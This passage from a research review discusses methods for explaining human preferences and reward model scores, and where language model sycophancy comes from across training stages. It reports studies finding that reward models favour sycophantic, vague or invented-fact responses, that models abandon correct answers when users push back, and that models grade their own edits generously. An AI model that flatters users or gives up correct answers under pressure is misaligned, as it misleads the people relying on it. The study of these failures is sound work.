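An edit test removes one of the main sources of circularity. The outcome is a new choice by a person or a new score from the reward model, so the coder's opinion of the response can't directly affect it. But that opinion can still influence which explanations the coder proposes, how it edits the response and whether it approves the edit. If the editing and checking models both mistake warmth for agreement, an error that Hansen's reconstruction test could also miss, the researcher will credit people's choices to the wrong attribute.

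In RewardExplainer, OpenAI models wrote the first explanations, made the edits and judged them. GPT-5-mini gave its own edits an average of 9.6 out of 10 for adding a behaviour and 9.3 for removing one. GPT-4.1-mini gave them 9.5 and 9.2. He and colleagues report no human ratings, and scores this high seem inconsistent with edits like the one to the cattle response. The model that looks for evidence in step 3 also sees the scores of both responses, which may bias it towards finding the behaviour in the winning response.

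The editing model's style may also introduce some bias. If a reward model scores that style higher, every rewrite may gain a few points. Comparing two rewrites, as RATE does, is a sensible precaution even when the researcher doesn't need the rest of the method.

Language models can at least propose unflattering explanations for preferences. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model repeatedly propose and refine possible biases. They found that a leading reward model often favoured responses with invented facts or redundant spacing, a feature few people would have put in a codebook.

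The best safeguard is to have people code a random sample of the edited pairs without telling them which attribute the model was supposed to change. A few hundred pairs are enough to reveal a consistent misreading, so this takes far less work than coding a whole dataset.

### Choices, scores and behaviour

An explanation can be about people's choices, the scores of a reward model trained on those choices, or the behaviour of a model trained with those scores. Evidence about one may not apply to the others.

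In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared how people and reward models judged the same pairs of rewritten responses. Using the double-rewrite method, they made responses longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more sycophantic or vaguer, with 100 pairs for each attribute. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored it. On average, the five attributes correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's preferences (+0.36).

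Models can match people's overall preference rates while disagreeing with them on individual pairs. For sycophancy, the reward models picked the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority of people on roughly 40% of the pairs. Language model judges picked it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A researcher who used such judges in place of people would greatly overestimate how often people prefer sycophantic responses.

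The study also shows how existing pairs can mislead. In the reward models' training data, when only one response had the attribute, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time and the one with a structured format 65.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the association with people's choices was lower for jargon and considerably higher for structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that an attribute stands out more when nothing else changes. The people and prompts also differed between the two sets of pairs, so confounding is only one possible cause of the discrepancy.

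Their rewrites made unintended changes too. In their example of lengthening a response about exercise, the new version also gains jargon ("muscular fortification") and new details, such as exercising for 30 minutes a day.

A reward model can differ from the people whose choices trained it because it starts as a language model that already has tendencies. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that ten leading open reward models differ significantly on several dimensions of human values. They trace these differences to the language models the reward models were built from, so analyzing the choices alone would not reveal them.

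To show that choices influence scores, researchers have to change the training data and retrain the reward model, as in WIMHF's relabelling experiment. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this by adding pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted attribute. The gap between how often the reward model and people favoured the altered responses fell, on average, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Disagreement on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and rose slightly for sycophancy.

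### Where a model's sycophancy comes from

The link between scores and behaviour is the hardest to establish, because preference training is only one of several training stages. A language model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then usually learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then learns from preferences. Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to preferences, and many later papers repeated the claim without testing the earlier stages.

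Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested them on three families of open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage, using three measures of sycophancy. In the pushback test, a user challenges the model's answer, and the score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. The opinion test measures how often the model sides with the user's stated view, where 50% would be neutral. The social test covers advice and measures behaviors such as emotional validation and failing to question the user's assumptions.

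| Test | Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
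| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In the other five, it lowered the score or left it unchanged. After fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% of what it scored after preference training. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion test, came from a further training stage that rewards answers a program can check.

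The preference data still favoured sycophancy. Yang and colleagues identified a direction in each model's internal activity that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers that don't, and measured how strongly the training texts activated it. In all three families, chosen responses activated it more than rejected ones. But the fine-tuning data activated it about as strongly on average, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference pairs. A researcher who studied only the choices would have found this preference and could easily have blamed it for the model's behaviour.

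The benchmark scores are better evidence than this internal measure. The datasets that activated the direction most tended to contain words like "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect cheerfulness. For SmolLM3, the dataset that scored highest on this measure was a collection of summaries, where flattery would be unexpected.

The study has other limits, several of which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Language models judged the answers. Much of the fine-tuning data came from stronger models that had been through preference training, so human choices may have indirectly shaped the data.

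It is also unclear how much of the preference data records human choices. One SmolLM3 dataset has both a large and a small Qwen model in its name, so its pairs may contrast a strong model's answers with a weak one's. Yang and colleagues also scored a separate dataset of human preferences, which activated the direction less than either the fine-tuning or the preference data did. The results are therefore stronger evidence about how these three model families became sycophantic than about how human choices can affect a model.

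These results also don't show that preference training is harmless. A model that already sides with the user 92% of the time can't become much more sycophantic, and other developers may train much harder on preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found weak preferences for agreement, which is consistent with human choices playing a small role but doesn't establish it. A more direct test would start from one fine-tuned model and train two copies on preference data, one on the original pairs and the other on pairs rewritten so that both responses agree with the user equally. Any difference in sycophancy between the copies could then be attributed to the human choices, provided the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered.
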